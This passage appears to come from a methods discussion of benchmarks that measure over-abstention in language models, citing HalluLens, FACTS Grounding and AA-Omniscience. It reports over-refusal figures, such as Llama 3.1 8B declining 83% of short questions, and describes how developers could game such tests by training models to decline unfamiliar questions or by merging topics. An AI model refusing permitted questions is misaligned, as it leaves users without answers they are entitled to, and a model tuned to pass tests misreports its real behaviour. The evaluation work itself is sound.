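Over-abstention can also look low because the control questions are easy. Ma and colleagues took most of their absent weaknesses from categories unrelated to the paper's real weaknesses, which probably made them easier to rule out. They call for harder cases. Question format can have a similar effect. In *HalluLens*, Llama 3.1 8B refused 83% of the short questions but only 23% of the requests for longer answers based on Wikipedia. The benchmark draws its short questions equally from ten levels of difficulty, so a report could give the refusal rate at each level.

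A lab could also game a published test by training its model to answer the control questions and decline anything unfamiliar. The model would then have a low over-abstention rate on the test but a high one for users. Writing new questions each time, as *HalluLens* does, prevents this. It reduces reliability only slightly, since repeated runs varied by about one point on average and only 2.8% of the answers in a checked sample were wrong. FACTS Grounding instead keeps 859 of its 1,719 examples private. Cheng and colleagues average the public and private results, so a model that gained 10 points on the public half by training on it would gain five points overall. Reporting the two scores separately would show the gap between them.

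A pooled score can hide differences between kinds of task, as well as a topic that a model declines entirely, as in the earlier example of two models with identical totals. On the FACTS leaderboard, Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-4.1 have similar overall scores (51.3 and 50.5), but Claude answered 30.6% of the questions that test memory correctly, while GPT-4.1 answered 51.5% correctly. Cheng and colleagues advise readers to look at each task separately.

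Breaking results down by topic takes a large test. With 50 known questions in a topic, an over-abstention rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 11 points. A test with 42 topics, like AA-Omniscience, would need 2,100 known questions for even that precision, or about 10,500 questions overall for a model that gets 20% right. Testers with fewer questions can combine similar topics, but they should choose the groups before seeing the results. Otherwise a developer could merge a topic its model always declines with one it always answers.
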